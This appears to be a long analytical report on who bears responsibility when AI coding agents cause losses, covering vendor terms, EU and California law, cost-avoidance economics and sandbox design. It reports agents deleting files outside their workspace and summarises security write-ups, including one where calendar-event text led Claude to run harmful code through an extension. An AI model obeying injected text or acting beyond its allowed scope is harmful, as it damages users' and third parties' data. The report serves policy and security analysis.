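A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 under Anthropic's consumer terms or $240 under OpenAI's terms, and might not get even that for lost files. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for all damages, direct and indirect, so the cap matters mainly if a court refuses to enforce the exclusion. OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's commercial terms exclude indirect losses and list lost data among them. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and a claim would depend on which version of the terms applied to the customer.

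A user may even have to pay the vendor. Anthropic's consumer terms require her to cover the company's losses and legal costs from claims related to her use of Actions. If one of her clients sued Anthropic over files the agent had deleted, Anthropic could try to make her pay. OpenAI's Terms of Use require this only of businesses and other organizations. The indemnities in Anthropic's commercial terms mostly concern intellectual property, the customer's data and prohibited uses, so they probably wouldn't apply to an agent's ordinary mistake.

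Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts responsibility for other developers' add-ons. Under OpenAI's service terms, users agree to use third-party apps at their own risk, and OpenAI may review those apps but does not have to. Anthropic's consumer terms treat third-party integrations the same way. Someone harmed by a malicious add-on would have to pursue its developer, who may be anonymous.

Courts may not clarify these terms soon, because arbitration seldom produces a public ruling that later customers could rely on. OpenAI's Terms of Use require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days, and they bar class actions. Users can still go to small claims court, which would suit many lost-file cases. Anthropic's commercial terms also require arbitration.

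Birhane (2026) analyzed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and users' rights. She notes that established research shows people do not understand such terms well, even though the terms legally bind them.

### What "trust this folder" covers

Vendors often leave a risk with users on the grounds that the users accepted it. Two disputes in 2026 were about how much a user accepts by answering Claude Code's trust dialog. Anthropic had already fixed flaws that let a project's code run before the user answered, so researchers turned to what could run afterward.

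*TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, examines MCP servers that come with a project. The project's own settings could approve such a server in advance. Once the user had accepted the folder, the server could start outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges, without a separate prompt from Claude Code.

Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability because, in its view, a user who accepts the trust dialog for a folder consents to everything the project configures. It regards the dialog as the security boundary, so it does not count code that runs after the user accepts as a breach.

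Adversa AI objected that users weren't told what they were accepting, though it did not dispute Anthropic's right to put the boundary there. An earlier version of the dialog included a warning that a project's MCP file could execute code, and an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. The newer version reads "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with "Yes" already selected. It says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder, but doesn't mention MCP servers or access to the rest of the computer.

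Adversa AI also called the warnings inconsistent. If a project tries to switch off approval prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" selected. Adversa AI considers an unknown MCP server more dangerous, yet Claude Code showed no such warning for one. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an extra layer of defense for one of them. In its view, the lack of a second warning elsewhere does not mean a boundary is missing.

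Other companies follow the same convention. Adversa AI tested four command-line agents, and all four could start a project's servers after one confirmation, with acceptance preselected. Google's Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Cursor's agent gave a general warning about them, while GitHub's Copilot CLI, like Claude Code, did not mention them. Gemini's users could make a better-informed choice, but they were equally exposed once they accepted.

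Anthropic's argument from consent is harder to apply to automated build servers, where Claude Code runs unattended and skips the dialog. Although someone chose to run the agent there, no one is asked about each change a stranger proposes.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) raised the issue of how long consent lasts. In its example, an open-source maintainer trusts her own project folder once. Months later she switches to a stranger's proposed version of the code to review it, and Claude Code applies the stranger's configuration without asking her again.

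Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Trusting a folder covers whatever the user later loads into it, including other versions of the project, as it does in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Immersive Labs' researcher agreed that this was consistent with Anthropic's threat model, which defines the attacks the product should withstand, but thought the threat model was wrong. The researcher argued that trusting a repository does not mean trusting every change that anyone proposes to it. Opening a file in an editor is also less risky than starting an agent that may execute the project's configuration.

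The researcher suggested recording a fingerprint of each configuration file when the user accepts the folder, and asking the user again if a file changes. The researcher conceded that some users would click through the new prompt too. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate approval prompt for the MCP servers in a project's file, and some sessions that skip it.

### Extensions with full access

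A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over Claude Desktop extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation from Anthropic's marketplace. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the browser security company LayerX points out that the extensions look like browser add-ons but run outside a sandbox with full access to the computer. LayerX demonstrated that text in a calendar event could lead Claude to run harmful code through another extension, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

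Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions was outside its threat model. It said that users choose which of these servers to run and that the servers' access depends on the user's own permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes a spokesperson as saying that a victim would need to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution as with other third-party software.

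LayerX researcher Roy Paz answered that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be productive, but that their makers don't consider themselves responsible for users' security. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer.

LayerX emphasizes that the attack needed no confirmation when it happened, while Anthropic emphasizes that the user had given permission earlier. Both accounts can be true. But someone who connects her calendar and separately installs a tool for running commands may not realize that a calendar event can trigger that tool. LayerX thinks Claude should need her explicit consent at least once before it passes calendar data to a tool like that.

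CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that no one, including Anthropic, disputed the basic facts. The case reopened an argument about whether vendors should ship secure products or companies' security chiefs should adjust the settings.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. A contract cannot limit this liability toward the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim.

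A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and how people can be expected to use it. If an agent's sandbox is off by default, the vendor could point to instructions for turning it on, and the claimant could answer that it was foreseeable that most people would leave it off.

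The directive makes some of this easier to prove. A court can order a vendor to disclose evidence, which might include an agent's logs. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It can also reduce compensation if the claimant was partly at fault.

For AI agents, the directive's biggest restriction is on the kind of data it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and they can claim for destroyed data only if it was not used for professional purposes. The directive's recitals (introductory notes) exclude even data used partly for professional purposes. A vendor could therefore be liable under the directive if its agent deletes a family's photos, but not if it deletes a company's contracts. Under the recitals, there may also be no material loss if the victim can restore the data free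 of charge. Nick Davidov, who got his family photos back from iCloud, would probably have had little to claim.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive whose definition of a product does not mention software. This cutoff is easier to apply to products that don't change after sale than to an agent installed in 2025 that has updated itself every week since. Courts will have to decide when an update makes such an agent a new product.

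The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, governs how manufacturers design and maintain products with digital elements. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027. Products will then need a "secure by default configuration" to the extent that the manufacturer's own risk assessment makes this relevant. Custom products are exempt from this requirement if the business buying them agrees. The regulation doesn't mention sandboxes for agents, so authorities may have to decide whether an agent that starts without one complies. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

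The duty to report security problems started earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. An accidental deletion by an agent would not trigger this duty. Attacks like those in the trust-dialog dispute might, because the regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, even if the manufacturer's threat model excludes it.

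The regulation could help victims win compensation under the Product Liability Directive, though it provides none itself. The directive requires courts to presume a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. From late 2027, someone who lost personal files could use an insecure default as evidence in a claim.

### California

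California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, whether they developed the system, modified it or only used it.

AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't create a new right to compensation, so a claimant still needs another legal ground, such as negligence or breach of contract. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The rest of California law determines how responsibility is divided between vendor and user.

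### Government advice

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts more responsibility on software makers than their contracts do. In the secure-by-design principles it first published with partner agencies in 2023, it urges makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products that are secure by default, at no extra charge. It also wants them to replace "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which explain how to relax its settings and what the risks are. Under this advice, a coding agent would ship with its sandbox turned on.

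Six government agencies, led by Australia's Cyber Security Centre, have also issued guidance on adopting AI agents. Neither document is binding, though a court could consider official advice when deciding whether a vendor or customer took reasonable care.

### A photographer's lost files

Suppose a freelance wedding photographer in California has paid $20 a month for an individual Claude plan for the past year. She uses Claude Code to sort her pictures and has never turned on the sandbox. She starts it in this season's folder and asks it to delete some test shots, but it mistakenly deletes a folder elsewhere on her drive. That folder held the only copies of a couple's wedding photos, along with pictures from her own vacation. She refunds the couple's $3,000 fee, and they want further compensation.

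The sandbox would have blocked this deletion because the folder was outside the workspace. If the photos had been inside the workspace, the photographer would have had little reason to blame the default setting.

Anthropic's consumer terms apply even though she was working, so she could recover at most $120, and only if a court refused to enforce their exclusion of all damages. California does not enforce contract terms that excuse fraud or willful injury, but shipping a product with its sandbox off is unlikely to count as either. With Codex, the cap would be $240, but she would have had to switch the sandbox off herself, which would weaken her case.

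The couple's most obvious claim is against the photographer, under their contract with her. Because of AB 316, she cannot defend herself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Anthropic could not use that defense either if the couple sued it, but it could point out that the photographer ignored its advice. The photographer could reply that Anthropic chose the default. AB 316 allows both arguments, and courts have had less than a year to apply it. A negligence claim against Anthropic would face other obstacles, because American courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses and have not settled whether deleted files count as damaged property. If the couple won, Anthropic could try to recover the money from the photographer under the consumer terms.

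A photographer in Ireland would have somewhat different rights. Under one edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), her contract is with the company's Irish subsidiary, so she might not have to pursue a company in the United States. If she used OpenAI's agent, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* would apply. Under its European terms, OpenAI has promised customers "reasonable skill and care", and it acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee. But EU law generally defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade, so the guarantee probably would not help with a loss at work. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also lists a liability cap in those terms of $100 or 12 months' payments, which applies only as far as the law allows.

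Under the new Product Liability Directive, she could claim for her vacation pictures if the agent was placed on the market after December 9, 2026 and a court found it defective. She could not claim for the wedding photos, because she used them in her work.

It is less clear whether the couple could. The photos were private to them, but the files were part of the photographer's business. The directive does not specify whose use of the data counts, and the broad exclusion in its recitals suggests they would lose. Even if they won, much of their loss would be sentimental, and the directive leaves compensation for that to national law.

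## Should users be responsible for isolating these tools?

The vendors' contracts leave most losses with users, and a careful user of Claude Code has to switch on the sandbox herself. Whether this is how it should be involves two questions, who should isolate the tools and who should pay when isolation fails. The answers can differ, just as a landlord may have to install a smoke alarm while the tenant's insurer pays for furniture damaged in a fire.

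### What the user knows

The best reason to leave isolation to users is that they know their own files and tasks. A user knows, for example, that her `old_drafts` folder holds the only copy of a novel, and that an agent sorting her receipts doesn't need to open it. Vendors can't know this, and software is poor at inferring it. Noyan found that a trained model withheld a needed permission in about a fifth of tasks.

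But someone can know which files matter without knowing how to keep an agent away from them. The novelist may not realize that a command she approves can write outside the folder where she started the agent, or that a symbolic link can lead out of it. Her knowledge of her files is a good reason to let her choose the folders, but not to make her set up the isolation herself.

Users also differ in how much risk they want. Willison writes that Claude Code without approval prompts "feels like a completely different product", and describes three projects he finished that way within 48 hours. Someone with good backups and nothing private on her laptop risks little by working this way. A contributor to the forum discussion *dangerously skip permissions* suggests running agents on a system you don't care about and controlling which personal information goes onto it. *Legal Responsibilities Using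 Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that once a user agrees to use a service, she is responsible for using it safely and the provider answers only for serious bugs.

That transfer is fair only if she knows what she is accepting, and a trust dialog that doesn't mention MCP servers is a poor way to tell her. It is also unfair if the laptop holds her clients' files, because that risk isn't hers to take. The same paper gives the agent the "ultimate responsibility" for shielding users from harm and cleaning up messes that involve third parties. But an agent has no money, so a person or a company will have to pay for the cleanup.

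Anthropic's engineers point out that the average Claude Code user already runs `npm install`, which downloads other people's code, from untrusted sources several times a week. Developers can also argue that if users can manage that risk, they may be able to manage an agent too.

Installing a package and running an agent's commands carry somewhat different risks. Everyone who installs a given version of a package gets the same code, so one victim can warn the rest, and a cautious developer can stay on a version that others have used for months. An agent's next command, however, may be one that nobody has ever run. If unknown packages are dangerous, that is a reason to isolate them too, and a sandbox around the agent's commands can do that.

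### A boundary from the company you distrust

A user who does not want to rely on the agent's vendor still does so if the vendor also supplies the sandbox, because one bad update could change both the agent and its sandbox. *The agent cannot guard itself*, a post on a personal blog, describes a related problem in which users are tempted to let the model help configure a sandbox that is part of the same family of running programs it is supposed to constrain.

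Anthropic has published the source code of its sandbox runtime, so outsiders can inspect the boundary. This helps even people who can't read code, because a researcher who finds a flaw can report it. But in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and an audit of the runtime does not cover those decisions.

An isolation boundary that users build themselves could easily be worse. Even Anthropic's custom proxy let Cowork's files out, and a user working alone is unlikely to do better.

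She doesn't have to write her own sandbox, however. *Sandboxing*, by a library technologist who disclaims expertise in the subject, describes running Claude Code in an ordinary virtual machine with one shared folder. Standard software provides the isolation, and the technologist only had to set it up. This setup may still have a gap, because the technologist is pleased that copy and paste works between the virtual machine and the desktop, and a shared clipboard can also carry a copied password into the virtual machine.

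The independence argument therefore supports getting the boundary from someone other than the agent's vendor, but that doesn't have to be the user. Willison's external sandboxes make this practical, because a user who loses confidence in either the agent or the sandbox can replace it and keep the other. The sandbox also keeps its own log of network requests, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of what it contacted.

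The value of isolation that is independent of the vendor depends on the threat. The deletions that Docker collected were mistakes by agents that nobody had tampered with, and a vendor's own sandbox can stop many such mistakes. Independent isolation matters more against an attack like the one on Amazon's Q extension, which came through an official release.

### Why users turn down security advice

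Telling users to isolate their agents is security advice, and people have ignored security advice for decades. Adams and Sasse investigated why in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), a study of office passwords. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company.

Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month, so a rule intended to improve security had made it worse.

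Both companies had stopped issuing passwords and let employees choose their own. Employees then had to create secure passwords, but the companies rarely told them how. One employee thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. Adams and Sasse describe creating a secure password as a skilled design job, which employees had to do without adequate training or feedback.

Configuring a sandbox is a similar but harder job. A user who allows connections to every address under a large company's domain gets no sign that she has allowed too much, because everything still works.

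Adams and Sasse reject the idea that users are inherently careless. Most users in their study were security-conscious when they saw a need for it, and at the construction company, where the threats were obvious, people handled their own passwords very well. This gives some support for leaving isolation to users and explaining the dangers better. However, the study was small and relied on people's own accounts. In the more recent survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard about incidents with agents did not report being more careful.

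Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users often have good economic reasons to reject security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. The average user then loses 6 minutes per year, or just under one second per day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

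Herley made the same calculation for phishing, using an estimate that 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent 10 hours cleaning up, the average across all users would be 2.22 minutes a year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

Approval prompts do badly on this test. With Herley's illustrative figures, a single 20-second prompt takes as much time as is worth spending in about 20 days. A sandbox does better because users spend most of the time once, on setup. A sandbox that took an hour to set up and needed no maintenance would save that much time in ten years, or in only six months if each loss took 200 hours to repair, perhaps because a client's project had to be rebuilt.

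Herley's case is weaker for agents than for phishing in one important way. His bank customers rarely lost money because banks refunded them, but nobody compensates a user whose agent deletes a folder. Under the US rules he describes, a customer who reported an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it could lose at most $50, even if she had written her PIN on her card. Nobody knows how often agents destroy files, so there is also no equivalent of the 0.37 percent figure.

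Most people who work without a sandbox have not weighed the drawbacks and decided against one. In Prasakis's survey, most of those who had never used a sandbox had not considered it. Herley warns against reading his paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. He thinks people would follow advice that gave them more benefit for their effort.

In *When Security Doesn't Make Sense*, a column for Microsoft developers, Platt (2011) argues that software makers are at fault for the losses that result when they give instructions they know, or should know, users won't follow.

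### The cheapest cost avoider

Herley asks whether a precaution is worth its cost, while the legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked who should take it. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Melamed write that economic efficiency suggests putting the cost of accidents on the party who "can most cheaply avoid them", whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

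Suppose an agent has 10,000 users, and each year 1 in 200 of them loses files outside the workspace, at an average cost of $2,000. Those 50 losses total $100,000, or $10 per user. Each user could isolate the agent with an hour's work a year, worth $40, or the vendor could spend $60,000 a year on a sandbox that is on by default. The default sandbox would break a tool for 1,000 users, who would each spend half an hour fixing it, adding $20,000. In this example, either kind of isolation prevents all 50 losses.

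| Who isolates the agent | Yearly cost of isolation | Yearly losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each user | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| The vendor, by default | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

The vendor can prevent these losses at the lowest cost. But if users bear the losses, each would have to spend $40 of her time to avoid an expected loss of $10, so she sensibly does nothing. The vendor has no direct reason to spend $60,000 on a sandbox either, so the losses continue even though preventing them would cost less. If the vendor had to pay for the losses, it would build the sandbox.

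The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. With only 1,000 users, accepting the losses would cost $10,000, less than isolation by either the vendor ($62,000) or the users ($40,000). The developer of a small free agent therefore has less reason to build a sandbox than OpenAI does, though reusing somebody else's would cost much less than $60,000.

Some users also have much more to lose than the average. If a small law firm's files are worth $500,000, the same 1-in-200 risk costs it an expected $2,500 a year, so it should spend the hour even if nobody else does.

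Friedman warns in *Implications of Coase for Law* that it is often far from obvious who can avoid a problem at lower cost. Airport noise, for instance, would bother people less if the planes were quieter, if the houses were soundproofed, or if wheat fields surrounded the airport instead of houses. Losses from agents could similarly be reduced by a vendor's sandbox, a user's backup or a cheap second laptop.

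If it is unclear whether a precaution is worth its cost, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever is best placed to judge. With agents, the knowledge needed to judge is split between the vendor, who can measure how often its agent goes wrong, and the user, who knows how much a mistake would harm her.

When it is unclear who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, one approach is to put the cost on whoever can most easily persuade the right party to act. This favors making the vendor responsible, because it could offer every user a discount for keeping the sandbox on. A vendor's 10,000 users would have to find one another before they could pay it to build a sandbox, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

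The test works best when one precaution can replace the other. A backup and a sandbox only partly overlap, because the sandbox keeps private files from leaking and the backup restores files the agent was allowed to change. The vendor may be the cheapest avoider of harm to the tax returns outside the workspace, and the user may be the cheapest avoider of harm to the contracts inside it. It makes more sense to assign responsibility for each precaution separately than to make one party responsible for all of them.

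Coleman (2005), a legal philosopher who once shared much of Calabresi's approach, raises a deeper objection in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, an essay on Calabresi's influence. He argues that counting costs leaves out what people owe one another. Suppose a vendor knowingly ships a dangerous flaw to meet a launch date, and the agent wipes a customer's records. Even if the customer could have prevented the loss more cheaply with a backup, the vendor failed to take proper care of her interests. For Coleman, that failure is a reason for the vendor in particular to repair the harm.

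Coleman also explains that prevention and compensation can be handled separately. A fund can pay victims while fines discourage dangerous behavior, and New Zealand has replaced lawsuits with such a compensation scheme for many kinds of ordinary accidents. In the example above, a fee of $10 per user would pay for every loss, but it would not bring back anyone's family photos, so the sandbox would still be necessary.

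### Vendors with little to lose

Vendors have less reason to prevent losses if their contracts leave those losses with users. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how legal scholars would change that through product liability and the doctrine of unjust enrichment, under which courts could make companies give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. The scholars expect the financial pressure to lead companies to make safer products.

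An article from the Cato Institute makes a similar case for holding carmakers liable for accidents. It argues that the present rules require drivers and courts to weigh costs and benefits without being equipped to do so, and that manufacturers are best placed to reduce the costs and insure against them. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because an agent's user chooses the folder, the task and often the add-ons each time, whereas a car's controls stay the same from one journey to the next.

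Banks provide a working example of the same idea. A bank that must refund even careless customers has a strong reason to detect fraud. But a bank can monitor transactions and sometimes reverse them, whereas an agent's vendor cannot restore a file it never stored.

Vendors have reasons besides liability to invest in safety, such as their reputation and the demands of large customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both built sandboxes for their coding agents while disclaiming nearly all liability for lost files. Only OpenAI's sandbox is on by default, and liability can't easily explain that difference, since neither company would have to pay much. More liability might still lead Anthropic to turn its sandbox on by default, but it could also lead a volunteer to withdraw a useful free agent, because one claim could ruin them financially.

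The case for leaving the risk with users is weakest when the harm falls on someone else. If a photographer's agent deletes a couple's wedding photos, the couple suffers the loss without having chosen the agent, its settings or the photographer's backup habits. An employer may not know that an employee has installed an agent.

This doesn't automatically make the vendor responsible, because the photographer has obligations to her clients too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents of agents taking unauthorized, irreversible actions put such harm within what a deployer (whoever puts the agent to work) "knows or ought to know". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes a more cautious view, because negligence in UK law requires foreseeable harm, and an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, some of which its user could not foresee. The paper predicts that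 negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers become better known.

These positions are compatible. After a year of published accidents, the photographer can foresee that the agent might delete a folder, even if she cannot foresee which one. Isolation and backups protect against that danger without requiring her to predict a particular command. People who handle other people's files for a living should make sure that both are in place, even if someone else supplies them.

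It would be harsh to expect a beginner to isolate these tools. *Operational Agency* (2026) puts most of the responsibility on the developer when the user is naive. Under its approach, if an agent starts helper agents that the user cannot observe, the developer could not blame the user for failing to stop them.

### When strict defaults backfire

Experts object that strict defaults get in their way. In *Agentic coding techniques*, Lee describes giving Codex a well-defined job and finding a pull request ready for review 45 minutes later. To avoid constant interruptions for approval, he has to use a mode that automatically approves every request. He calls this mode "extremely unsafe", so he runs the agent in a sandbox. A less patient user might skip the sandbox.

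Adams and Sasse observed that employees who had to get around one password rule lost respect for the company's other security measures and disclosed their passwords more often. Experts can also stop using a product, and the vendor's defaults then no longer protect them. Zechner (2025) writes in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* that he liked Claude Code when it was more basic, and he went on to build his own agent.

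However, these complaints are mostly about interruptions and complexity, and a strict sandbox need not interrupt users often. Alpert (2025), a software engineer, praises Codex's strict default sandbox. Experts seem to tolerate a firm limit better than constant questions.

Vendors also do not know each user's local circumstances. They cannot distinguish a company's private package server from any other unfamiliar address, so a useful default must allow exceptions. Letting a developer allow one site for one project keeps the rest of the boundary in place. If she can only turn the whole sandbox off, she will probably do so when she is busy and forget to turn it back on.

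Some users will turn off any protection, but that is a weak argument against enabling it by default, because users who never open the settings will stay protected. Anyone who turns it off will at least have chosen to.

### Four compromises and three users

Most practical proposals divide the work between users and somebody else. Three hypothetical users can help test them. A hobbyist is building a website for her choir on the family laptop, which also holds tax returns. A professional developer at a small software company has the keys to its customers' servers on his laptop. An office worker at an insurance company uses an agent to sort letters about claims.

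| Arrangement | Hobbyist | Professional developer | Office worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default that users can loosen | Protects her without any setup | Works if he can make narrow exceptions | Works until a confusing error tempts her to switch it off |
| Isolation matched to ability | May overestimate her | Gives him a weak boundary around valuable secrets | Gives her a strong boundary |
| Limits set by the employer | Does not apply | Works if exceptions are quick | Works well |
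| Boundary from the operating system | Works if she only has to pick a folder | Difficult, because his tools read files all over the disk | Works for files but not for email or shared systems |

A safe default helps hobbyists most, because they would never have set up a sandbox themselves. They are also the most likely to follow the first forum post that recommends disabling it. Products for hobbyists should therefore make it easier to share one more folder with the tool than to turn off the sandbox.

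Anthropic matches isolation to the user's ability, which leaves the developer's secrets behind the weaker boundary. It considers it a failure to give experts too much friction or everyone else too much trust. But a vendor mostly knows only which product someone has installed. The hobbyist may have chosen Claude Code because she can't write code, yet its approval prompts are designed for people who can read commands. Only the office worker, who uses Cowork, gets the isolation she needs. A vendor that knows neither a user's ability nor what she could lose should use the stronger boundary by default.

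Employers know more about both. Anthropic says administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary when judging an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks. In Cowork, administrators can limit which folders the agent may open on an employee's computer and decide which local MCP servers to allow. This suits the office worker because her company owns the claims letters, answers to the people who wrote them, and can set the limits once for the whole department.

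An employer's security rules can also clash with how people work. The technology company that Adams and Sasse studied required individual passwords for group work, but the staff wanted shared ones. A department at the construction company required group passwords for personal information such as email, but its staff wanted individual ones. If an employer takes a week to approve a new website for the developer's agent, the developer may move the work to his own laptop.

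iPhones and Android phones take another approach by giving each app private storage that other apps normally can't open. When a user attaches a photo to a message, the operating system can show her a picker and give the app only the photo she picks. Her choice also grants access, so she doesn't need a second prompt. The command shell applies the same principle when it opens a file for `cat`. An agent on a laptop could work the same way. The hobbyist would pick her website's folder, and the operating system would keep the agent out of everything else.

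This would partly answer the independence argument, since the maker of the operating system is usually not the maker of the agent, though Google and Microsoft make both. The phone model also offers less protection on the network, because a typical app can connect to any address, so a hijacked agent could upload the folder she picked. And an agent is often useful because it works across many programs and folders, which phones prevent apps from doing. Alpert thinks people cannot confidently give an agent access to a whole laptop without a major redesign, which Apple and Microsoft may be working on.

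Operating systems already supply many of the parts needed to isolate an agent. Cowork's virtual machine relies on Apple's software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows, but Anthropic had to decide to use that software and configure it. Until operating systems isolate every agent themselves, only the vendor can do it for the hobbyist.

The most reasonable division of responsibility is for vendors to ship a working isolation boundary that is on by default and built, wherever possible, from components they did not write. Users or their employers should choose what goes inside the boundary and keep backups of it. Professional developers can reasonably take on more of the work if they own the files at risk or have the owners' consent.

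### Something has to be trusted

Nobody could follow zero trust if it meant trusting nothing, because each of these arrangements relies on something. A process sandbox relies on the kernel to enforce it, a virtual machine relies on the hypervisor, and a list of folders that the agent may open relies on whoever wrote it.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that this problem extends to compilers. He described an attack in which someone changes a compiler's source code. The changed compiler secretly adds a back door when it compiles the login program, and when it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both behaviors to the copy.

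The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result, and then restores the original source. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program now finds nothing wrong. But whenever someone rebuilds the compiler from that clean source, the installed version puts both changes back. The moral of *Reflections on Trusting Trust* is that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

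The attack weakens the claim that people can trust an open-source sandbox because they can inspect it. They can inspect the source, but they run a program that somebody built from it. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a partial remedy. A checker builds the compiler from its source using a second, unrelated compiler and compares the result with the suspect compiler. If the builds are otherwise repeatable, a difference reveals tampering. The check relies on the second compiler not containing the same trick, so it reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it.

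One forum contributor recommends running these tools on a system you don't care about. He would not trust a virtual machine to contain an agent on a computer he depends on, because coding agents are already nearly as good as human experts at finding exploits. A separate computer avoids that risk, but its owner still has to trust the network it shares with her other machines.

Some components are safer to trust than others. A hypervisor does a narrower job than an agent, does not take instructions from web pages, and has withstood years of attacks. A Mac user already has to trust Apple's kernel, since it could read all her files. Using that kernel to enforce the sandbox doesn't require her to trust anyone new, but using a custom proxy written by her vendor does.

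The person who writes the policy needs a similar check, because even a perfect hypervisor will share the wrong folder if the user selects it. An agent that can edit the list of shared folders can in effect write its own policy, so the list must be stored where the agent cannot change it.

"Untrusted by default" can then coherently mean that a new agent starts with no access except what somebody has deliberately granted for a task. Its maker's reputation does not widen that access, and something outside the agent's control enforces the limit. The user can still trust the kernel, as long as she knows that she does.

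It is also incomplete until someone specifies which part is untrusted. When the hobbyist turns on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, she stops relying on the model's judgment about which files its commands may change. She still has to trust Anthropic's harness, because it runs outside the sandbox. If she runs the whole agent in a virtual machine from another supplier, she no longer has to trust the harness with her tax returns. A malicious update could then damage the choir's website and send its files wherever the network rules allow, but it could not reach the rest of the laptop unless the virtual machine failed or she had shared the wrong folder.
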